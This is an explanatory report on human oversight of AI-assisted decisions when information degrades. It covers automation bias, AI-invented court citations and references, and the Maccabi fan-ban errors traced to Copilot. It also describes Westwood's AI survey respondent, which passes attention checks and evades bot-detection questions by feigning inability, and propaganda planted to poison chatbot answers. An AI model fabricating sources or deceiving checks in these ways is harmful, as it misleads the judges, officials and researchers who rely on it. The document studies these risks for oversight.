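# Human oversight of AI-mediated decisions when information quality declines

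## What is human oversight of an AI-mediated decision?

An AI-mediated decision is one that a person makes using material an AI system has produced, summarised, ranked or filtered. Human oversight is the arrangement that lets a person understand, question, correct or stop what the system contributes. The person who does this for a particular decision is the reviewer. Organisations use such arrangements when they settle benefit claims, diagnose patients, choose job applicants and assess intelligence, and they usually rely on the reviewer to notice when the system goes wrong. Whether the reviewer notices depends partly on the quality of the information that the reviewer and the system receive, which can decline even when the office, staff and software stay the same.

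In an invented case, a woman who works part-time applies for help with her rent. Her employer's payroll software files her March wages twice, so the government's wage database shows £1,840 for a month in which she earned £920. The income limit is £1,500. She spots the mistake and sends the benefits office a letter with her payslip, and a clerk scans both into her file as pages 41 and 42 of 60. An AI system then processes the file, compares the March figure in the wage database with the limit, and produces a half-page summary for the official who will decide. The summary lists her income as £1,840, omits the letter and recommends refusal. The official reads it, sees that the figure matches the database, and refuses the claim.

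The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as active involvement in which someone monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. (Legal definitions are a separate matter.) The official who made that decision had full authority to make the opposite one, but evaluated very little. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when the person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as by preventing harm. If someone accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the EDPS regards the decision as equivalent to an automated one.

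### What the system does and what the reviewer sees

The system in the benefits office summarises and recommends. It could play other roles, and in each one the official would see something different.

| Role of the AI system | What the official sees | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending | A proposed outcome, perhaps with reasons or a score, beside the file | How the system weighed the evidence |
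| Summarising | Half a page in place of 60 | Whatever the summary omits, unless he opens the file |
| Ranking | All the claims, in the system's order | Claims near the bottom that he has no time to reach |
| Filtering | Only the claims or documents that the system passes on | Everything it holds back |
| Acting subject to approval | A request to approve a step, such as stopping a payment | The grounds and consequences of the step, unless the request sets them out |

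A recommendation is the easiest of these to dispute, because the official can check a definite proposal against the file. Filtering is the hardest, because he cannot overrule the system on a claim that never reaches him. As the EDPS points out, even a recommendation depends on earlier choices about which data count and what to infer from them, so the person who makes the "final" decision joins the process late.

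Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, observes that a person who understands nothing about an output can still satisfy an approval rule that requires only a yes or a no. His example is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, which asks its user to permit a command whose consequences the user cannot realistically assess in the time available. He does not object to all quick approvals, since a one-word yes can follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it.

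### Information quality and the three places where it falls

Information quality is how accurate, complete, current, traceable and independent the material for a decision is. The doubled wage figure is inaccurate. The file would be incomplete if the clerk had scanned the letter but missed the payslip, and out of date if it still listed a partner who moved out in June. A line such as "the claimant has undeclared income" is untraceable if nothing connects it to a page of the file. Independence is easier to overlook. If the tax office, the housing department and the benefits office all show £1,840, the official may take this for three confirmations, but if all three copied the figure from one payroll filing, he has only one piece of evidence.

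Information quality can decline in the outside sources, in the AI system and its data, or in the summary or selection given to the reviewing official. The ways the official can discover the fault depend on where it occurs.

The employer's double filing is a fault in an outside source, as a forged payslip or a letter generated in the name of a nonexistent landlord would be. Checking the summary against the wage database will not reveal the fault, because the summary took its figure from that database. The database is a shared source, meaning that both the AI system and the reviewer depend on it, so a fault in it misleads both. Only evidence that did not come from the database, in this case the claimant's own letter, can expose the fault. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that the growing use of AI to generate information at scale may lower the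 quality of information available to people and about them. Poor information about people is the risk to the claimant, because an institution decides about her using a record she did not write.

Now suppose the wage database is right but the AI system is still applying an old income limit of £900. The file is sound, and the fault is in the system and its data. An official who knows the current limit can see the mistake without opening the file, provided the half page states which limit the system used.

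The missing letter is a fault in the summary. The office had the letter, and the official could have read it in a minute had he known to look. He can guard against such omissions by reading files, but that uses up the time the summary was supposed to save. The claimant was unlucky that a bad source supplied the false figure and that the summary also left out the one document that contradicted it.

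### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence for it warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows an output that is wrong, as the official did, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, the official would make an error of omission by paying another claim on which the rent on the form differs from the rent on the lease, because no warning appeared.

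*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which people do not consult readily accessible contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. An official who never opens page 41 shows the weak form. One who reads the letter and still refuses the claim, because he assumes the system allowed for it, shows the strong form. On this account, an error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within reach, and errors caused by an unreasonable workload are excluded. If the claimant had never written, the official would have made the same wrong decision without any bias. This matters when the quality of sources declines, because an official who has learned to be more sceptical still cannot correct a false figure that nothing in his file contradicts.

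Concerns about human oversight of automation predate AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed industrial plants and flight decks, where designers automated what they could because they thought human operators unreliable, then left the operators to do the rest and watch the machine. Citing studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills fade without use, yet operators must take over just when the process is behaving abnormally and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to judge whether a computer's decisions are acceptable when the computer was installed because it decides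 better than people do. She added that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control.

Much of her short argument paper about control rooms also applies to a benefits official, although he has no dial to watch or reactor to shut down. After two years of reading half-page summaries, he will be out of practice at reading files. The camouflage she described also has a counterpart. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident prose as fact. A bad summary may therefore look no worse than a good one.

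In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), eighty students performed a simulated flight task. Half had instruments and a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do, and the other half had only the instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. The students underestimated how often the aid announced events, guessing about 81% when the true figure was 94%.

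Pilots, who have more at stake than students in a laboratory, behaved in much the same way. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, then said in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In another student experiment, Skitka found that neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction affected either kind of error. Explicit training about the two errors reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change the number of omissions.

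What people say about a system is therefore a poor guide to how they use it, so Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust. They also describe the opposite failure, in which people ignore correct advice, often after seeing the system make a mistake. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers have not settled on one way to measure this, according to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Two rates cover most of what a benefits office would need to know. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer overrides, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides.

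### Two standards of success

Oversight can succeed in two senses. A person using the AI system may make better decisions than the system alone, so their review adds value. Or the person may decide at least as well with the system as without it, so the system has done no harm. A person's unassisted baseline is how well they decide without the system.

An arrangement can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose that the official would decide 80 claims in 100 correctly by himself, and that the system's recommendations are right on 90. Working with the system, he catches 6 of its 10 mistakes but also overturns 9 of its 90 correct recommendations, and ends with 87 right. He does better than he would alone, and the office would still have made fewer mistakes by sending out the recommendations unread. A colleague handles complicated claims, on which she is right 92 times in 100 unaided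 and the system 80 times. She catches 8 of its 20 mistakes, overturns 2 of its correct recommendations, and ends with 86. Her review improves on the system, but the system has made her worse at her job. (The general condition under which review helps belongs with the question of when a human check improves a decision.)

In the flight experiment, Skitka reports 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events for students with the aid and 83.68 for students without it. The aid itself was right on 88, so the aided students did almost exactly as well as the machine they were supposed to be checking. The published abstract emphasizes the better performance of the unaided students, who did far better on the events that the aid failed to announce.

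Research on generative AI shows a similar split. The usual terms are "human augmentation", when a person with AI does better than the person alone, and "synergy", which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reserves for a combination that does better than both the person and the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores), but they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The exact values are somewhat uncertain because AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects came with a measurement of the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether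 the person added anything.

The standard an office should apply depends on whether it would otherwise send out the recommendations unread or go back to reading files. Under both standards, as counted here, a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment count as equal mistakes, though a claimant facing eviction would consider a wrongful refusal worse.

An arrangement's standing can also change when information gets worse. If the payroll fault spreads and false wage figures spoil 20 more of the 100 recommendations the first official reviews, the system alone is right on 70. If claimants' letters in the files contradict those figures, and he still catches 60% of the mistakes and overturns 10% of the correct recommendations, he ends with 81 right and his review is worth far more than before. If there are no letters, he catches none of the new mistakes and ends with 69 right, slightly fewer than the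 system alone. Working without the system would hardly help him with those 20 claims, because he would look up the wages in the same database.

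## How is the information that decision-makers receive getting worse?

The payroll error in the rent case was an accident that corrupted one record. Outside sources can also get worse on a large scale, because anyone with a chatbot can now produce citations, letters, comments and recordings much faster than recipients can check them. Courts offer the best evidence of this, since judges who find invented citations often say so in public rulings.

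### Invented citations in court

When a lawyer asks a chatbot for earlier decisions that support an argument, it may supply one that no court ever made. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who studies these errors, explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that legal citations always follow the same format, so an AI system can easily fill in the template. No lawyer knows every past case, so looking up a citation is the only way to find out whether it is real.

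*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) is a database of rulings in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. With a few exceptions, it excludes allegations. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). One of the earliest is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court and the other side challenged them, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

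Many of the errors are less blatant than invented cases. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, classified 3,609 errors and found that 53% were citations to nonexistent cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A misdescribed case is harder to catch than an invented one because a search for its name succeeds. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) cites the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

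*Payne v. State*, a Georgia murder case, shows that many people can read an invented citation without noticing that it is fake. In 2023 a jury convicted Hannah Payne of killing Kenneth Herring, a driver she had chased after a collision. She asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, the assistant district attorney, used AI software to write the state's brief opposing the request and then to draft an order for the judge to sign. She did not check the citations in either document. In September 2025 Judge Jewel Scott signed an order taken largely from Leslie's draft, and Payne appealed.

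Law&Crime's *Appeal of murder conviction thrown into turmoil over citations to 'nonexistent cases'* reports that Leslie's draft ran to 37 pages and the signed order to 33, so someone had edited the draft, but both had the same number of citations. Nels Peterson, chief justice of the Supreme Court of Georgia, counted at least five citations to cases that do not exist and at least five more to cases that do not support the point. Payne's own lawyer on appeal, Andrew Fleischman, had every reason to look for faults in the order but missed these. He told the court that he sometimes does not read all the cases his opponent cites.

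Land (2026) gave the court's decision in *Payne v. State* on 5 May. By then, Leslie had identified twelve more cases in her trial filings that the software had supplied and that did not support her argument, and had withdrawn nine authorities from her appeal brief. The court suspended her from practising before it for six months and ordered twelve extra hours of legal training. It also cancelled the order denying a new trial and told the trial court to write a new one without help from either side's lawyers. Eight months after the first order, nobody had ruled on the merits of Payne's appeal.

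Peterson has said that such citations do fairly little harm as long as judges look up the cases lawyers rely on, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice* (2026). That is a lot to assume, and Scott was not the only Georgia judge who failed to do so. *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) dealt with a divorce order that relied on nonexistent cases. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) describes a third such order, which the plaintiffs' attorney had drafted in a dispute with a school district.

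Once a judge signs such an order, the invented case appears in a real court document, where other lawyers or AI systems may find it. Legal database publishers have had to choose how to mark these citations, which is the subject of UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### Invented references in medicine

Doctors face a similar problem indirectly, because they follow clinical guidelines that rest on review articles, which in turn cite studies. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers, and counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate stayed at about four fabricated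 references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, began to climb in mid-2024, and reached 56.9 per 10,000 in the first weeks of 2026. It was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers.

The timing fits the spread of chatbots, allowing for the months between submitting a paper and publishing it, though Topaz and his colleagues do not rule out fraudulent "paper mills" or changes in indexing. In *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz told CBS News that an AI tool he was using to polish one of his own papers inserted a fake reference, which got through several rounds of peer review before an editor spotted it.

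In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audits 111 million references in four research archives and estimates a far higher total of 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. The archives include papers that no journal has reviewed, and the two teams counted differently, but a large gap remains even after allowing for these differences. Both audits show an upward trend, which deserves more confidence than either total.

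### Mass-produced comments and survey answers

Mass-produced text can mislead decision-makers about how many people hold a view. US agencies invite public comments on proposed rules and must answer the significant points. When an advocacy group sends 10,000 copies of a form letter, staff can group the copies and answer them once. A language model can word each letter differently, which makes the same campaign look like 10,000 people writing independently.

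In 2019, before ChatGPT was released, a Harvard student named Max Weiss tested whether machine-written public comments could pass as human. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* reports that he sent 1,001 of them to a federal website about an Idaho health insurance proposal, and that they made up more than half of all the comments received. People he asked to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew his comments.

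More recently, *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used word frequencies to estimate that by late 2024 about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau showed signs of AI assistance. This estimate measures writing habits and gives little indication of whether the complaints are honest. A customer whose bank really did overcharge her may ask a chatbot to word her complaint, and a regulator who rejected it for that reason would lose good information.

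Surveys are easier to corrupt, because researchers pay strangers to answer them online and see only the completed questionnaires. They have relied on attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, to screen out careless people and simple bots. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent to test these checks. He gave it a persona with an age, an education and a political outlook, and a memory of its earlier answers to keep them consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Other questions are meant to catch machines by being too hard for most people, and it got past those by pretending it couldn't answer them.

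Each survey that Westwood's automated respondent completed cost about five cents, against the $1.50 or so that a human respondent typically earns. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven close national polls before the 2024 US election. His experiment shows that the usual defences fail against a competent attacker, but not how many answers in existing surveys came from machines. Nobody can work that out with the checks that his respondent passed.

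### Fake exhibits and the liar's dividend

Evidence about facts can be synthetic too. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted a video of a witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski found that it was a deepfake, a recording that AI had generated or altered to imitate a real person, and dismissed the case. Written evidence takes less skill to fabricate. *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами* (GSMinfo) summarizes a Guardian investigation that found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with AI-invented material. One concerned a woman whose former husband had threatened her and her children with a knife. The police officer on the case gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of conversations with her and asked for a forceful, emotional victim statement that would move the judge. The threats were real, but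 Copilot wrote the statement, which a court would read as the victim's own account of how the threats affected her.

When recordings can be faked, people embarrassed by a real one can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. Tesla's lawyers tried a similar defense in 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. They declined to confirm that recorded remarks by Elon Musk about the car's self-driving features were genuine, arguing that he is a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge was not persuaded and provisionally ordered Musk to answer questions under oath.

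Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured how well politicians can win back public support by falsely calling a real scandal misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real scandals and then saw different responses from the politician involved. The false claim won back some support, and did better than an apology or silence. It worked against written reports but largely failed against video. Most of the data come from before convincing synthetic video was cheap to make, so video may now offer less protection against such claims.

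A judge can at least demand testimony about where a recording came from. The benefits official in the rent case has less to go on. If he has heard that people now generate payslips with AI, and therefore gives the claimant's letter and payslip less weight, he will lean harder on the wage database, which was wrong. General suspicion of documents does not make him a better reader of this file. It strips out the one independent source he had. (Ways of establishing where a document came from are a separate subject.)

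### Content planted for chatbots

Some false material is aimed at chatbots. They learn from web pages, and many also search the web before answering, so a propagandist who publishes enough pages may get a claim into their answers without persuading any human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimates that the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites with few visitors, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. An analyst who asks a chatbot about Ukraine would see only a fluent answer, perhaps with a link to a site that looks like a local newspaper.

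NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request for help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48%, and gave no useful answer in the rest.

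Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok about the war and related claims, and found disinformation in 5% of the answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. Most of those references appeared in answers about obscure claims that reliable outlets had hardly covered. They concluded that the chatbots were using whatever sources existed on those claims, and that there was little sign of successful manipulation.

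The two results conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was already pushing, and two of its three kinds of prompt invited the wrong answer, so its 33% describes chatbots tested under difficult conditions. NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies that want to avoid such errors, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The 5% is closer to the rate an analyst would encounter on a well-reported subject. But propagandists can exploit gaps in coverage, and an analyst tends to ask a chatbot about things that newspapers have not covered. If the chatbot cites Pravda because no other source exists, she receives the same false statement whether or not anyone planted it for her.

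### Who pays for the checking

In all these cases, misleading people takes less effort than establishing the truth. Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Holding the Line*, a report from a workshop of journalists and technologists, point out that faking is easy, checking is slow, and calling a true report fake takes almost no effort. They expect checking to get slower still, because the sources reporters used to check against, such as a website, a public record or a voice on the phone, can now be fake too, so reporters have to verify those sources first.

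Suppose a benefits official receives 100 letters from landlords, one of them fake, and needs 15 minutes to confirm each by phone. He will spend 25 hours to find one fake that took a minute to write. If ten of the letters are fake, he spends an average of two and a half hours for each one he finds. Checking therefore looks least worthwhile when fakes are rare, which is when an office is most likely to stop checking.

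Checking a sample of references does not solve the problem either, because it usually misses the fabrications in a typical affected paper. Topaz's team found a urology paper in which 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated. A reader who looked up three of those 30 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. But the affected papers in the audit contained an average of only 1.4 fabricated references, and a paper in the archive has about 39 references. If one of 39 references is fake, looking up three at random finds it about 8% of the time.

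Judges have started to complain about the time that false AI citations take up. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, a federal judge in Laredo, Texas, says her busy court has few resources to spare for finding them. A magistrate judge in New York who found five invented cases in one motion had to research the law on lawyers' misconduct instead of settling a routine point of procedure. Long AI-written documents add to the work. The president of the Law Society of England and Wales, quoted by GSMinfo, complains that an AI system produces 60 rambling pages where a lawyer using his own judgment would write three.

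*Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) discusses a prediction by the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara that people will sensibly discount all digital evidence, true or false, if fakes look real and checking takes far more effort than generating. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that readers have no easy way to tell good sources from bad. An official who knows a housing association and has its phone number does not need to treat its letters like a stranger's. Discounting harms people most when their evidence comes from someone the office has never heard of, such as a tenant's private landlord.

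### The case that the decline is overstated

Charlotin, who has read more of these rulings than most people, does not think that invented citations are a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, an article by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares some 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, or one in 41,000. Clio concedes that the count includes only errors that somebody caught. The ratio also understates how often briefs contain invented citations, since many lawsuits end without anyone filing a brief that cites authority.

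The number may be falling as well. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline to better AI models. Legal Reader, using the same database, says the problem is accelerating, because there were 574 American cases in the first half of 2026 and 526 in all of 2025. Both accounts are accurate, because there were far more cases than last year but fewer each quarter since the winter. The counts for the latest quarters may still rise as Charlotin hears of more rulings. They also lag behind the errors themselves. In Payne's case, the false citations entered the record months before any court exposed them.

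Some independent evidence supports the view that the models have improved. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* relays a report in *Nature* on researchers who retested 50 well-known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest almost never attributed information to a nonexistent source. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, and Topaz, asked to comment, noted that people still use older models. Even if models invented fewer cases, misquoted and misdescribed real cases would remain, and those take longer to find.

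Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation are overblown. False stories were already plentiful, but most people saw few of them because they mostly read mainstream sources, so a larger supply need not mean a larger audience. Better-looking fakes also add little when crude ones already satisfy those who want to believe them. Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar view in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), finding that about half were not meant to deceive and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Narayanan also co-wrote *Holding the Line*, and the two positions are compatible, because a fake that changes few votes can still take up a day of a newsroom's time.

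This argument is persuasive about voters but much weaker about officials, whose job is to read what people send. Limited demand protects voters because they can ignore a dubious website, and most do. But a judge has to rule on the motion in front of her, and a regulator has to deal with the comments that arrive, whoever or whatever wrote them.

No figure yet gives the share of bad material in what an ordinary decision-maker receives. Charlotin's count is a minimum. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, gives three reasons: many false citations go unnoticed, judges do not mention all those they notice, and most rulings come from state trial courts whose decisions never reach the searchable databases. The reference audits come closest to a true rate, because they cover whole archives and a reference either exists or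 does not. A landlord's letter can't be checked that way, so to learn how many of his letters are fake, the benefits official would have to pick some at random, including ones that look perfectly good, and phone the landlords.

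## What is lost when AI summarises or filters the evidence?

People who rely on an AI system to summarise or filter evidence can still make a bad decision when the sources are good. Summaries and filters are supposed to leave out almost everything, but they do harm when they omit or alter something that would have changed the decision.

### Four distortions

The official reads a half-page summary of the rent claimant's 60-page file. An invention is a statement in the summary that nothing in the file supports. For example, the summary might include a phone call on 3 April in which the claimant confirmed her income, when nobody had phoned her. The official can catch this by looking for a record of the call.

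Overgeneralisation turns a limited fact into a broad claim. Suppose the claimant paid her rent late once, in February, and the summary describes her as a late payer. As with a misdescribed court case, checking the file may reassure the official, because it does contain a late payment. The same error can occur in summaries of research, as when a drug that helped 200 men over 60 is described as helping patients in general.

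An omission leaves out something that matters to the decision, as the summary did with the claimant's letter.

The order of a summary can mislead even if every sentence is true and nothing important is missing. An official may take a claimant's objection for an excuse if he first reads that a database puts her £340 over the income limit, and only reads in the last line that she disputes the figure. If he had read about her payslip first, he might have thought the database was wrong. The effect is stronger in a ranked list that the reader has no time to finish.

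### Why omissions are the hardest to see

The official can doubt an invented phone call because it appears in the summary. If the half-page summary contains twelve statements, he can check them all with twelve searches of the file, and links from each statement to its source would make that quicker. But no link would lead him to a letter that the summary omits, so all twelve statements could pass and he would still not know that the letter existed.

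If he doesn't read the whole file, he could open six of its 60 pages at random, but that would give him only about a 19% chance of finding the letter or the payslip. He would do much better to open the pages the claimant sent in, because they are the most likely to contradict the office's records.

Measuring omissions requires someone who knows the whole case. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, used simulated patients, each with a written profile that five clinicians had validated. Their chatbot, PreA, asks patients about their symptoms and history before they see a specialist, then writes a report for the specialist. The researchers compared it with a second version, which they had trained further on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics. Across 300 simulated patients, the second version omitted a needed diagnosis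 in 90 cases and needed tests in 118. It also left out parts of the history that guidelines recommend, and sometimes the patient's age and sex. The recorded consultations had been short, with averages between about one and a half and four minutes, and the chatbot had learned the doctors' shortcuts. These results show how training on ordinary practice can produce omissions, but not how often a good system omits things, because the researchers rejected this version.

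A specialist would notice some of these gaps, because a report with a heading for the diagnosis and nothing under it looks wrong. An earlier illness that the report never mentions leaves no such blank. The benefits office could create one by requiring every summary to include a line for "evidence from the claimant that contradicts our records". The system would then have to list the letter or put "none", and the official could check a "none" by opening what the claimant sent. This works only for the kinds of omission that the form's designer anticipated.

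### What a perfect review of a shortlist cannot recover

A filter omits whole cases. If an employer receives 1,000 job applications, of which 40 are strong, an AI system might shortlist 50, including 30 of the strong ones. A manager who read all 50 with perfect judgment would reject the 20 weak applications and keep the 30 strong ones, but would never see the other 10 strong applications.

She has caught every mistake she could see, but has recovered none of the 10 strong applicants the system rejected. The system looks excellent to her because three in five of the applications she reads are strong, compared with one in 25 of all those received. She cannot tell from the 50 she reads whether the system missed 10 strong applicants or none. More time or skill would not help, because she never sees the applications it rejected.

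She can check the rejected applications. The system rejected 950, so a random 10% check means reading 95, almost twice as many as are on the shortlist. On average she will find one of the ten, and about 35% of the time she will find none.

Checking a tenth of the rejects does little to rescue applicants, since nine of the ten wrongly rejected applicants would still lose out in a typical year. The check is more useful for monitoring the system. If she finds one strong application in that tenth, her best guess is that the system missed about ten. Finding none would not show that the system missed none, because even with 28 strong applications among the rejects, one check in 20 would find none of them.

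She could instead read the 95 applications just below the cut-off. If the system's scores are at all informative, she should find more than one strong applicant there. She would miss those the system badly misjudged, for example because it gave no credit for a foreign degree, and those may be the errors an employer most needs to know about.

Ten missed applicants may also be fewer than the manager would miss if she read 1,000 applications herself in a week. To find out, she would need to know how many she misses without the filter, and few offices measure that before they buy one.

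### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters

In October 2025 West Midlands Police gave false information from an AI tool to a group deciding whether football supporters could attend a match. Aston Villa were to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November. On 16 October the city's Safety Advisory Group, in which the council, the police, the club and others discuss the safety of events, decided on police advice that no Maccabi supporters should come. A police report to the group later that month referred to a match between Maccabi and West Ham United on 9 November 2023. That match never took place, and the claim came from Microsoft's Copilot.

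The dates rule out the possibility that the supporters were banned because of something a chatbot made up. Two official accounts make it possible to reconstruct events more closely. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gave the preliminary findings of the police inspectorate, which Cooke then headed. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), published a month later, is the report of a parliamentary inquiry that had seen further evidence from the force.

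The police had reason to worry, because in early September they received intelligence that people in some local communities were calling on others to arm themselves. They still planned at first to let the visiting supporters attend. They changed their minds after reading official Dutch reports and holding a video call on 1 October with Dutch commanders, who had dealt with disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the call. The West Midlands officer who took part turned his handwritten notes into an email and threw the notes away, and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had told him.

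On 7 October a police commander briefed the group orally. The briefing was broadly accurate, apart from a colleague's remark about burning flags. Two days later the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale for keeping the supporters out. The officer then in overall command replied in a letter on 10 October that described the Amsterdam disorder as organised and aimed at Muslim communities, with people thrown into the river. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the questionable information in this letter came from an AI search. The police did not repeat the letter's errors at the meeting on 16 October, when the group decided on the ban, but Cooke thinks the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended it.

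The prime minister called the ban the wrong decision, and the group met again on 24 October to reconsider it. For that meeting the police wrote a much fuller report, the one that mentioned the West Ham match. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in it.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match; a Copilot search produced the claim |
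| 5,000 officers policed the Amsterdam disorder | The Dutch police deployed 1,200; they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Over 200 of the visiting supporters had links to the Israeli military | A mixture of several sources, wrongly stated as fact |
| 500–600 supporters apparently targeted Muslim communities | Supporters targeted individuals, not residential communities |
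| They tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police spoke of one flag; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles |
| They threw innocent people into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

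The West Ham match was invented. The claims about taxi drivers and injured officers each overgeneralised by turning one incident into several, and the claim about the river reversed who had done what to whom. Cooke traced only the match to Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee concluded from confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, but did not specify which. People can turn one assault into several without AI, so AI may not be responsible for every error in the table.

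Several people could have caught the errors. The force had a dedicated structure for validating intelligence, but not everything in the report passed through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The Safety Advisory Group did not press the police on the evidence, although official accounts of the Amsterdam disorder were public. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, told the Home Affairs Committee in December that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, though his inquiries were continuing. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the intelligence. The Sunday Times caught the errors when it obtained the police report and asked the Dutch police about it, who did not recognise some of what it attributed to Amsterdam.

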